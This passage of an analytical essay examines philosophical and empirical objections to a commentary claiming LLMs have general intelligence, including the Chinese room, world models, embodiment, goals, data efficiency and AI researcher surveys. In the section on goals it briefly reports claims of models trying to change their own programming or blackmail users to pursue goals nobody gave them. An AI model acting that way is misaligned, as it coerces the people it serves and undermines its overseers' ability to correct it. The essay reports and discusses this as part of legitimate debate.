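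Searle's general argument has three premises: programs are purely syntactic, minds have semantic contents, and syntax alone isn't enough for semantics. The philosopher David Chalmers parodies it with a cake. Recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The mistake is confusing the written recipe with the physical process of baking. A running computer is also a physical process, and its states may get their meaning from how they affect one another or from their connections with the world. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought a state has real content only if it has the right history, such as one of learning. This condition excludes an adding machine but perhaps not a network that learned its own procedures.

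Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that LLMs fatally undermine the Chinese room argument. Their success at answering questions can't do that alone, since Searle assumed the program's answers would be perfect. LLMs do make it less natural to picture the program as a rule book for Chinese symbols, because nobody wrote them one. A defender of Searle can answer that multiplying numbers is still a formal operation, and the argument was meant to cover every such operation. The remaining disagreement is about whether meaning can come from the right organisation of physical states, which the thought experiment doesn't settle.

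### What would remain if functionalism were false?

Functionalism might be wrong only about experience. Block imagined the people of China telephoning one another in the same pattern as the signals in a brain in pain, and asked whether it was plausible that the country as a whole would feel pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers have thought beliefs easier to define by their role than pains or colour experiences. Much of the current opposition to functionalism is also about experience. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) reports growing support for biological naturalism, which holds that computer chips will never give rise to consciousness. If that is right, it would do little to weaken the commentary's argument, which doesn't claim that LLMs are conscious. Chandaria and colleagues agree that intelligence and consciousness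 can in principle exist without each other, although they think that the features needed for each overlap a good deal.

If thought itself required a brain or something with the same causal powers, that would damage the commentary's argument far more. A person and an LLM could then give the same good answer, the person through understanding and the LLM through something else, so evidence that is good enough for a person would no longer be good enough for a machine. The commentary's evidence would therefore not show that LLMs have general intelligence in the same sense as people.

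The commentary's claim about what LLMs can do doesn't depend on functionalism. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the humanlike kind that involves a body and experience. It says that LLMs lack humanlike understanding but are capable of substantial abstraction and can transfer what they have learned between domains. Someone who accepts Searle's argument could still call an LLM AGI under the commentary's starting definition, just as we call a crane strong without supposing it has muscles. We would still need the same evidence from contests, unfamiliar games and office work to judge whether LLMs can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can.

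## Does general intelligence require a body, goals, a self or humanlike learning?

Someone can accept functionalism and still think that LLMs lack something general intelligence needs, such as a body or the ability to learn from a few examples. It's easy to assume that intelligence depends on these things because people have them. The commentary tries to separate what intelligence requires from what, in Johnson's summary, humans "merely happen to have" as a result of evolution.

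### World models

A world model is an internal representation of how things work, which lets a system figure out consequences it has never seen. For example, knowing the layout of a town, rather than just a memorised list of turns, lets someone find another way home when a street is closed. Critics suspect that LLMs have only the equivalent of the list of turns. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of this view from the researchers Yildirim and Paul, who credit LLMs with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that give useful predictions without a grounded understanding of concepts.

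The commentary replies that having a world model requires only the ability to answer counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan objects at Daily Nous that this conflicts with Searle's Chinese room argument, which the reply doesn't address. The man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but he could answer counterfactual questions in it as well as any others.

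Still, counterfactual questions are a harder test than the reply makes them sound. Johannes Kepler found a pattern linking the length of a planet's year to the size of its orbit. Newton's theory explains the pattern and adds the mass of the sun:

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{a^3}{GM}}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the year, $a$ is the planet's average distance from the sun, $M$ is the sun's mass and $G$ is a constant. If the sun were twice as heavy and the Earth's orbit stayed the same size, someone who knew only Kepler's pattern for our solar system would still expect a year of 365 days. Newton's formula gives 365 divided by the square root of 2, or about 258 days.

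Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried something similar on a neural network. They trained it to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it did so accurately even for systems it had never seen. They then trained it a little more on the forces acting on the planets, which should have been easy for a network that had discovered Newton's laws, but it did badly. The law of gravity that best fitted its answers made no physical sense and changed depending on which solar systems they tested.

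So good predictions don't guarantee a world model. But this network was trained only on orbits, while an LLM's training text includes many explanations of Newton's laws. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what any particular LLM has learned.

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six LLMs on 220 open-ended counterfactual questions, such as how the world would differ if smartphones had never caught on. These questions have no single right answer, so another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each answer supported its causal steps and covered the points on a marking scheme. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62 percent, and the lowest score was 51.99 percent. The models often skipped steps or reverted to real-world facts. GPT-5.5's causal steps were better supported on science and technology (73 percent) than on history and society (57 percent).

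These percentages measure the quality of explanations, not how many answers were true. The main results also compare the models only with one another, and many people would skip steps too if they had to describe a world without smartphones. The judge and the winner came from the same company, which raises a slight concern about bias.

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) divides the task into two parts. A model has to recognise that the question assumes a changed world, then reason consistently within that world. A model that does both has internalised the causal structure "at least behaviorally". That qualification will bother anyone who, like Hasan, takes Searle's argument seriously.

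For everyone else, the best evidence is GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games, because nobody had given it a list of turns for them. But the games are small worlds, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that models were still much less reliable about large, messy ones.

### Only words

Cottrell, a contributor to Leiter Reports, argues that LLMs have no notion of truth and falsity or of how things are outside text, and only predict what text should come next. Cottrell adds that people have bodies and have to find their way around the material world.

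Taken literally, the claim that LLMs know only words is out of date, because many also process images and some process sound. The contributor who blamed the mislabelled possums on poorly joined image and language components gives another example of this fault. The image component often learned from captions, which describe the general scene, so the combined system could describe a picture but couldn't count the cats in the background. This contributor expects better training to fix this, since AI systems built only to detect objects already find the cats.

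Brian Leiter used judges to make a version of the objection that isn't met by training models on pictures. Legal realists think that judges leave some of their real reasons out of their written opinions, so a model trained on the opinions isn't exposed to those reasons. Leiter answered the reply that such a model is only ignorant by saying that it is less intelligent than people who understand what the courts are doing.

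Another contributor thinks developers could train a model to decide more like a judge by having it justify decisions by principles from outside the law, or argue cases against other models in a simulated court. Leiter's objection seems to apply here too, because someone would have to know the unstated reasons to reward the right ones.

But the published record contains evidence of judges' unstated reasons. Courts publish who won, so a model could detect that two groups of judges cite the same doctrine and reach different results. Legal realists have also written a good deal about what they think drives judges' decisions. A model trained on all this could still miss what a judge says in private conversation, as would most lawyers.

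The wider point in the thread is that many human thoughts and experiences never enter any dataset, and that predicting other people is a large part of human intelligence. This limits what LLMs can learn from text. How much the limit matters depends on how often people's unrecorded thoughts differ from the enormous number they have recorded.

### Bodies

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) makes a strong case that bodies matter. AI systems struggle when conditions change, while living things cope with an open-ended world relatively easily. The paper attributes this difference to organisms being part of an environment that can hurt or kill them, and treats this vulnerability as one source of the ability to generalise.

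The commentary argues that critics require a body only of AI. It says we would credit intelligence to a disembodied alien that spoke to us by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. It also cites the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. It concludes, "Motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence."

Will Conner finds this reply unfair to the critics. Conner knows of no serious expert who thinks intelligence requires a *human* body, and many readily call some molluscs intelligent. Our intuition about the alien may also show only that it is intelligent, while the commentary's argument requires *general* intelligence. Conner adds that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals with the help of technology.

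Hawking had walked, talked and handled objects for years before he became ill. His case shows that someone can remain brilliant after losing nearly all movement, but it doesn't show that someone could become intelligent without ever having moved. The same objection applies to the brain in the vat if it once belonged to a person.

Conner thinks the real issue is whether a system gets feedback from its environment and adapts to it. This is a better requirement than a body because we can test for it, but it also supports the commentary's argument. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and fixes the mistake is responding to feedback. Astra did the same in the games, where it had to act to find out how anything worked. A model that answers one question and stops gets much less feedback.

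*What General Intelligence Requires* finds convergent evidence that human concepts are grounded in movement and the senses, but judges that the evidence doesn't show that general intelligence requires a body. A contributor to Leiter Reports says it remains unknown whether prediction and reward are enough to learn everything, or whether developers also need to copy some of the older, messier bodily systems that influence what people learn and want.

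In Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), roboticists argue that LLMs lack something profound despite their fluency. Elephants are intelligent without writing literature, but that doesn't show that a system that can write it needs a body to be intelligent.

### Goals

The commentary concedes that current LLMs don't form goals of their own, but argues that they "need not initiate goals to count as intelligent". It compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers, but only when asked. It adds that autonomy matters for moral responsibility, which is a separate question from intelligence.

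Conner says a student who claimed that general intelligence doesn't require autonomy would have to give more argument for it. A generally intelligent system plausibly must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Repeating that intelligence and autonomy are different doesn't show that a system can have general intelligence without autonomy.

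A contributor to Leiter Reports supplies the missing argument for the critics.

1. We call a response intelligent only relative to some goal that it serves.
2. General intelligence has to work in new and open-ended situations.
3. In such situations, nobody has specified the goal in advance.
4. So a generally intelligent system must be able to work out for itself what is worth doing.
5. A system that can't do this is only "a mere menu" of abilities, and the general intelligence belongs to the user who chooses from it.

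The same contributor thinks the oracle is a bad example, because the Greeks believed that a god with purposes spoke through it and chose to stay silent between questions.

The fourth step conflates the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing with the tendency to adopt goals without being asked. Only the ability follows from the argument. Suppose a town council gives a model its accounts and residents' complaints and asks what the town should do next year. The council hasn't set a more specific goal, so the model has to judge whether the flooding matters more than the library. If it chooses well, it can judge which goals are worth pursuing, even though it would never have considered the town's problems unprompted.

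Another contributor calls AI's lack of independent goals "more like a product choice" than a limit of the technology. Companies want predictable products, and a model that set its own goals would be a serious safety risk. Researchers have already built experimental agents that do this.

The commentary may also have conceded more than it needed to. A commenter at Daily Nous asked about reports of models trying to change their programming or blackmail their users, apparently in pursuit of goals that nobody gave them. Another replied that these were chatbots producing the kind of text they had learned from. That may explain a dramatic sentence in a chat well, but it is less satisfying for an agent with real tools, because the text it produces can have effects outside the conversation.

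The comparison of AI to an oracle that only answers questions looks dated now that agents can work for long periods. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese article on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, Astra can work by itself for several days on tasks that span different kinds of work. In the ARC Prize games, a player also has to infer what counts as winning. A person still starts the job or the game, but most employees also get their main goals from someone else, and we still regard the intelligence in their work as their own.

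The agents may not choose well, however. Huxiu also describes a small San Francisco shop that an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in the first four months. This is weak evidence, because it is only one shop and human shopkeepers go bankrupt too. But running a shop requires constantly deciding what to attend to next, and the failure is consistent with the weak judgement that models showed in office tests.

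*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that no such result could show that an LLM is an agent. On its account, we may find it useful to treat a model as if it had beliefs and desires, but they would mean nothing to the model itself, and it couldn't be the author of its actions in the way that moral responsibility requires. This could be entirely right without damaging the commentary's argument, because we can assess how well a model manages money without blaming it for the unpaid rent.

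### A self

The objection that LLMs lack a self can mean either that they have no sense of themselves or that there is no definite thing that the intelligence could belong to. One contributor to Leiter Reports thinks the commentary understates the debate about a sense of self. Developers have trained models to deny that they are conscious, so the denials aren't evidence either way. Researchers trying to build lie detectors for AI have found some signs that models represent these denials as lies, but the detectors are not very reliable yet.

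A commenter at Daily Nous says that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which of their answers to trust, whereas an LLM's errors are completely unpredictable. Knowing the limits of one's knowledge is a cognitive ability, so it falls under the commentary's definition of general intelligence whether or not it involves a self in any deeper sense.

The more unusual objection is that it's unclear what "an LLM" refers to when we ask whether one is intelligent. A contributor to Leiter Reports sees no natural line between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between your conversation with GPT-5 and someone else's an hour earlier. On this view, all of it is electrical activity in computers, which companies have divided into characters for marketing. People and dogs, by contrast, have separate bodies, so we have good physical reasons to count Kant and Marx as two thinkers. Another participant replied that they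 had indeed been assuming that LLMs exist.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are clearly distinct because each has its own parameters, fixed by its own training, and they differ in what they can do. Two conversations may use the same parameters with different text. We can therefore ask what a set of parameters can do across many conversations, just as we can ask how well a car model brakes without deciding whether all cars of that model are one thing.

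The objection exposes a problem in the evidence, because a model's parameters always run with other software. Astra's score on the unfamiliar games depended heavily on whether that software preserved its reasoning. Someone who attributes intelligence to the parameters alone has to explain which score measures it, while someone who counts memory as part of the system can use the higher score.

Companies also fail to distinguish clearly between their models. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result within days of calling Astra's release the start of an AGI era. But the AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. Someone arguing that Astra is AGI can therefore cite its formalisation and verification of the proof, but not the production of the proof itself.

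In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) describe human intelligence as social, embodied and collective, and think that comparing AI with isolated individuals leaves out something essential. If they are right, the commentary's human standard oversimplifies human intelligence. An ordinary adult does well in life partly because other people answer their questions and correct their mistakes. An LLM depends even more on what people have written, and it seems fair to allow both kinds of help in the comparison or neither.

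### How many words does it take?

Children learn to talk from far less language than LLMs receive. The comparison needs some arithmetic because researchers count a child's experience in words and a model's training in tokens. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a rough rate of 1.3 tokens per word. The developers of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese LLM, trained its larger version on 33 trillion tokens:

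$$\frac{33{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1.3} \approx 25 \text{ trillion words}$$

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives 30 to 40 million as an approximate upper bound on the number of words a child has encountered by age three. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) collects estimates ranging from 6 to 60 million by age five. *Reading Without a Reader* puts the total at about 100 million by age thirteen, though it could be half or double that. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives about 350 million for an average college-age person.

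| Age | Words experienced | DeepSeek's training words for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | At most about 40 million | At least 630,000 |
| 5 | 6 to 60 million | 420,000 to 4.2 million |
| 13 | About 100 million | 250,000 |
| College age | About 350 million | 73,000 |

A 20-year-old who has experienced 350 million words has averaged 17.5 million a year. At that rate, it would take about 1.5 million years to get through DeepSeek's training text.

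These ratios exaggerate the gap in one way, because DeepSeek learned a great deal that no child knows, including programming and university science. Comparing the amounts needed to learn the same skill would be fairer. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that a small model, Pythia-160M, rose from chance to 74 percent on a grammar test after training on about 230 billion words, which is still 2,300 times as many as a thirteen-year-old has experienced.

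The comparison also leaves out everything a child sees, touches and does while listening, such as being handed a cup when someone says "cup". In *Baby Scale* (2026), researchers trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months of age. The models made acceptable progress in grammar as the data increased, but did less well on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on artificial text. One possible reason is that children learn much of what words mean by seeing and handling the things the words refer to.

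### Do children learn differently?

Elisa Freschi, a commenter at Daily Nous, thinks the size of the gap suggests that babies recognise patterns while LLMs just absorb huge amounts of data. David Duffy asks whether the gap makes the two processes incommensurable, and Joshua Harris thinks it is strong evidence that they are.

Frank found a more precise difference. In his account, each word is a bucket, and each time a child hears the word, a drop falls in. The child learns the word when the bucket is full. Frank fitted a formula of this kind to the vocabularies of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. It can be written as

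$$\text{odds}(t) = c\left(\frac{t}{a_0}\right)^{\kappa}$$

- $\text{odds}(t)$ is the odds that the child says a particular word at age $t$.
- $a_0$ is a reference age, and $c$ is the odds at that age. Easier words and more efficient learners have a higher $c$.
- $\kappa$ (kappa) measures acceleration. If it is 1, every drop is the same size. If it is greater than 1, later drops are bigger.

Suppose the odds that a child says "spoon" at 12 months are 1 to 1,000. If $\kappa$ is 1, the odds double to 2 to 1,000 when the child's age doubles to 24 months. Frank's estimates of $\kappa$ for children range from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, the odds multiply by about 1,550, giving the child a 61 percent chance of saying "spoon" at 24 months. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can repeat "ibex" after a trip to the zoo.

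Frank then trained versions of GPT-2, an early LLM, on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The models' $\kappa$ was about 1, so they learned steadily but didn't get better at learning. Children may speed up because their memories mature and because the language they already know helps them work out the rest.

The study relies on parents' reports and a statistical fit, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Larger models can learn a new word from one or two examples in a conversation, but Frank notes that they typically gain this ability only after training on vastly more data than a child receives.

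### The slow chess master

The commentary accepts that LLMs need more examples than children do. It replies by comparing two chess masters who play equally well, although one took ten years to learn and the other took one.

But if both masters played a game that neither had seen before, most people would bet on the one who learned chess in a year, because we expect fast learners to do well at the next thing too. This is why Chollet and others treat learning quickly as part of intelligence. A system that had a thousand skills but could never learn another would struggle when the world changed and it needed new ones.

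An LLM that was trained inefficiently might still learn new skills quickly, because its initial training is a different process from what the finished model does when it meets something new. This seems to have happened with Astra, at least in games. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra's training was extremely inefficient, but it learned the games in fewer actions than people needed.

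The better remaining complaint is that Astra, as Huxiu points out, discards the shorthand it invents when a task ends, so it can't build on that shorthand in the next one. A person who had invented a good notation for one game would probably use it again. The chess master example doesn't answer this complaint, because both masters remember how to play.

A contributor to Leiter Reports wants to compare machines with people using the same amount of energy and space. Astra would do far worse than people on that comparison. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity, while running Astra on the full set at maximum effort cost $17,332. In the Nature commentary, efficiency is something intelligence may produce, not part of what intelligence is. This is a good answer to the objection, because we don't judge people's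 intelligence by how much energy they use.

### Too alien to count?

The last objection is that whatever LLMs have is too strange to call intelligence. In 2023, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski compared their arrival to the sudden appearance of a space alien that could talk to us "in an eerily human way" (quoted by Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review). An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences collects other adjectives, including "weird" and "blurry". It gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which scored as high as the top 0.1 percent of American high-school students in a difficult mathematics contest, although models of this kind can do surprisingly badly at much easier tasks.

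The commentary uses the word "alien" but denies that being alien disqualifies a system from having general intelligence. A generally intelligent system need not have every ability found in nature. No human can control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but we don't think less of human intelligence for that.

Feser agrees that intelligence needn't look exactly like ours, but objects that the commentary gives no criteria for when something is too different to count. Someone could claim that a stone is intelligent, for example, and answer every doubt by saying that intelligence need not resemble ours. The definition does exclude a stone, which can't do mathematics or anything else on the commentary's list of domains. It gives less guidance on a system that does brilliantly in half of those domains and makes bizarre mistakes in the rest.

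Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. They call this strange intelligence, as distinct from familiar intelligence, and reject the idea that AI progresses along a single line. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask whether an LLM has reached the human level, because there is no single scale on which to compare LLMs with humans.

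One contributor to Leiter Reports would give up the old category, and offers an analogy in which aliens arrive whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. Some people say it can't be a game because it involves no choices, and others say it must be one because the aliens do it for fun. The word "game" was useful until then, but arguing about whether it applies wouldn't teach us much about the aliens.

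The commentary's argument doesn't require going that far, but calling LLMs alien weakens it somewhat. Mitchell objects that one ability is a poor guide to the others, and that objection gets stronger the less a mind resembles ours. More of its abilities then have to be tested individually.

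## Why did 76 percent of surveyed AI researchers doubt that current approaches lead to AGI?

The most widely reported evidence of what AI researchers in general think is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) published the results in March 2025, in a report on the future of AI research that 24 experienced researchers had worked on. Of those who answered, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Scaling up usually means making neural networks larger and training them on more data with more computing power.

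### Who answered

AAAI invited its whole community to take the survey, and 475 people responded. About 20 percent were students. Two thirds worked mainly in universities and 19 percent in corporate research. Just over half were in North America, and most of the others were in Asia or Europe. Companies build the strongest models and can try them first, so most respondents had to judge by what was public. They also answered before any language model had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

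The 76 percent figure probably comes from far fewer than the survey's 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on AI with a physical body. The percentages in the ethics chapter, such as 49.38 and 71.88, are consistent with about 160 respondents. If a similar number answered the AGI questions, sampling error alone would be about plus or minus 7 percentage points. Self-selection is a bigger concern, since people with strong views on AGI were presumably more likely to answer those questions.

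The 76 percent combines the answers "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so it could include both researchers who gave scaling a 30 percent chance of success and researchers who gave it a 1 percent chance. The other 24 percent may include people with no firm view, so they don't necessarily all believe that scaling will succeed.

### What the question measured

Journalists reworded the question in ways that change its meaning. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* says it was about scaling up LLMs, which are only one current approach. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority doubted that neural networks alone would be enough, which is a much stronger claim because it covers neural networks that nobody has designed yet. That claim fits better with a question from the reasoning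 chapter, where 61.8 percent thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of the methods needed for human-level reasoning. Symbolic AI applies explicit rules to symbols, as a program that checks proofs does.

The survey asked how likely scaling up current approaches was to produce AGI, while the commentary claims that existing systems already have general intelligence. But someone who believed that the models of early 2025 already had it would hardly have said that scaling them up was unlikely to produce it. The answers therefore suggest that most respondents would have rejected the commentary's conclusion about those models, at least as they understood "AGI".

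We don't know what respondents meant by "AGI". According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the AAAI report notes that researchers have no agreed definition of AGI or test for it. A respondent who used the term only for a system that beats experts at every job could accept all of the commentary's evidence and still answer "very unlikely".

Researchers could doubt that scaling alone is enough and still expect AGI to come from scaling combined with something else, so the 76 percent figure does not show that they thought AGI was impossible. The Decoder reports that 70 percent of respondents opposed a pause in AGI research, which suggests they were not sure it would fail.

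### Do reasoning models and agents count as scaling?

"Current approaches" is ambiguous because the approaches were changing during the survey. Developers had begun to produce reasoning models by adding long practice on problems with checkable answers to the training. This practice is a new method if "scaling" means only bigger networks and more text, and the survey result then has little bearing on the resulting models. But if "scaling" includes everything laboratories were already doing in early 2025, today's models are largely scaled-up versions of those approaches, and their successes are evidence against the majority view.

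The AAAI report gives some support to both readings. Its reasoning chapter mentions "large reasoning models", alongside hybrids of neural and symbolic AI, as research that might fix the weaknesses of existing LLMs, which makes reasoning models sound like a departure from those LLMs. But according to The Decoder, the panel knew about the advances in reasoning models and still found fundamental shortcomings in current systems.

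Agents are equally hard to classify. The paper *Position* (2026) sees agentic systems as a route to AGI and contrasts them with scaling a single model, which it expects to bring diminishing gains. It also quotes DeepMind researchers who treated agents as a product of scale, writing in 2022 that one could obtain a widely capable agent "by scaling data, compute and parameters."

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how difficult it now is to judge the respondents' predictions. Claude, a neural network, wrote the proof in Lean, whose checker is symbolic software of a kind that AI researchers have worked on for decades. Respondents who wanted a large symbolic component could cite the checker as partial support for their view. But the checker only confirms or rejects the steps it receives, and Claude and Alpöge had to find those steps.

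The survey is reasonable evidence that most respondents didn't regard the models of early 2025 as AGI. It is much weaker evidence about the models that the commentary described a year later, and almost no evidence about those of late 2026.

### Is the disagreement conceptual, emotional or commercial?

The commentary attributes expert resistance to unclear definitions, strong feelings about human standing and commercial interests. The first explanation has the best support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that LLMs largely drafted and people directed and checked, compares answers from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69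 years between milestones that sound alike. Asking about the same milestone in different ways can also shift the forecast by ten to fifteen years.

Sarma and colleagues found that people still disagree substantially when they share a definition and have the same information, even among colleagues with similar training. One remaining dispute is whether scaling is enough, which is a question about how the technology works, not what "AGI" means.

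The idea that such doubts are emotional goes back to Turing, who in 1950 described a "heads in the sand" response to thinking machines. Johnson reports that the commentary's authors recommend meeting these feelings with "compassionate curiosity". Emotion may well explain some sceptics' doubts, but it doesn't explain Ben Goertzel's very well. He promoted AGI in the 1990s, when, he told Musser, anyone who talked about building thinking machines was treated as "a nutcase". He considers the human level an arbitrary point and fully expects machines to pass it, but he finds that GPT-6 Astra lacks a creative spark. He also says that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. This is hardly a criticism under the commentary's standard, which is human-level ability.

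The Decoder lists the AAAI report's technical reasons as weak long-term planning, an inability to keep learning, the lack of a structured memory for past events, and gaps in causal reasoning. None of the report's technical reasons concerns human uniqueness either. IBM's *Beyond big models* includes Francesca Rossi, who led the panel, among the sceptics, and reports that most respondents wanted AI to combine deep learning with structured reasoning and a better grasp of cause and effect. The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge that writers assume everyone has, and that a system that only watches can't test its ideas about causes by acting, but it doesn't claim that a body is strictly necessary for learning causes.

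Most of the reasons for these views can be tested, and they could be good reasons even if someone found them afterwards to defend an attachment to human superiority. Later models have weakened the complaint about planning more than the one about lasting memory. The panel also consulted people open to the opposite view, including Peter Norvig, who contributed to the AGI chapter and had co-written a 2023 essay announcing that AGI had arrived.

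AI executives can gain both from saying that AGI is close and from setting a demanding standard for it, since both encourage investors to pay for the next model. The commentary objects that industry leaders set the standard for AGI by what would be profitable. Fortune (2025) points out that company leaders' predictions of imminent AGI help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, had said AGI could come as early as 2026.

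Some researchers also benefit when funders doubt that scaling is enough, such as university scientists who work on symbolic AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a member of the AAAI panel, said in TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* that the huge investments in scaling "always seemed to me to be misplaced" without a comparable effort to understand the results. He could have been pleading for other kinds of research as well as making a scientific judgement. But financial interest would not have led anyone to expect Yann LeCun's position. While he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was building its own LLMs, he told AFP that scaling up LLMs would not produce human-level AI.

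Another reason for resistance doesn't fit any of the three explanations well. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to give well-founded answers about which goals are worth pursuing and who should choose them. A researcher who agrees might refuse to call any system AGI, however capable, because they think the term is bad for science.

### Have researchers changed their minds?

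Older surveys found opinion fairly evenly split. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed researchers who work on language technology, and 57 percent agreed that recent research had brought significant progress towards AGI. The organisers deliberately left the term undefined because no definition would have satisfied everyone. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence*, 45 percent of the experts consulted thought scientists would probably agree by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, and 49 percent thought this unlikely.

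The most thorough recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 to survey the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. They disagreed widely, but their forecasts typically fell well short of those of AI company leaders. LEAP defines "expert" broadly. Of the 277 experts in its *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and the others were economists and think-tank staff.

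LEAP asked its panelists about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, two to three months after the commentary appeared. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that costs at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. No human comes close to this level of performance, so a panelist could agree completely with the commentary and still expect AGI, as defined here, to take decades.

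The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happened, the median expected year was 2050. It would be easy to read this as a prediction of AGI by 2050, but the year assumes that the agreement comes at some point before 2100. The overall chance by 2050 is roughly

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4,$$

or 40 percent. This is only approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.

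Opinion has changed, though less than the technology has. LEAP repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, found that every group of forecasters it reviewed had brought its AGI estimates forward in recent years.

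The LEAP survey closed in May, before GPT-6 Astra and the Riemann proof, so it can't show how experts reacted to either. Reports from later in the year suggest growing alarm. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that the companies are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, describes experts who think that superintelligence could arrive in 2027. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

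Signed statements calling for AI to be slowed down aren't comparable with the AAAI result. People sign them because they already agree, and wanting to slow AI down doesn't show whether someone thinks AGI exists. *Position* said in May that very few researchers firmly accept that AGI has arrived, but cited no survey to support this.

### What can a survey settle?

A question's wording can influence the answers even when the sample is good. Thomas Dietterich, later a member of the AAAI panel, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking researchers for the probability of human extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens it. A similar objection could be made to the AAAI question, because asking whether "scaling up" is enough invites people to think of what scaling leaves out.

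The first LEAP survey had a different problem. It offered three scenarios for AI in 2030, and *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even the slowest described something close to AGI, so anyone who expected less had no suitable answer. The question also asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario. Expecting 20 of every 100 colleagues to choose rapid progress isn't the same as giving rapid progress a 20 percent chance. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for revising its report after critics explained this error.

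Experts have also underestimated AI progress. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would have an 80 percent time horizon of 3.4 hours on METR's software tasks. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos while the survey was still open. By September, Naam's rough estimate of the horizon was almost eight times the forecast. Experts who underestimated progress this much may also have been too doubtful about scaling, though being wrong about software tasks doesn't show that they were wrong about general intelligence.

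Whether current models are AGI depends partly on what "AGI" means, and a survey can help answer that. If most people who know a term well refuse to apply it to something, their refusal is evidence about what the term means. But that evidence is weaker when they disagree about the meaning, and AI researchers don't agree much on what "AGI" means. A more informative survey would name a particular model, ask researchers what they think it can and can't do, and then ask separately whether an individual person with those abilities would count as generally intelligent.

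## How does the commentary compare with other announcements that AGI has arrived?

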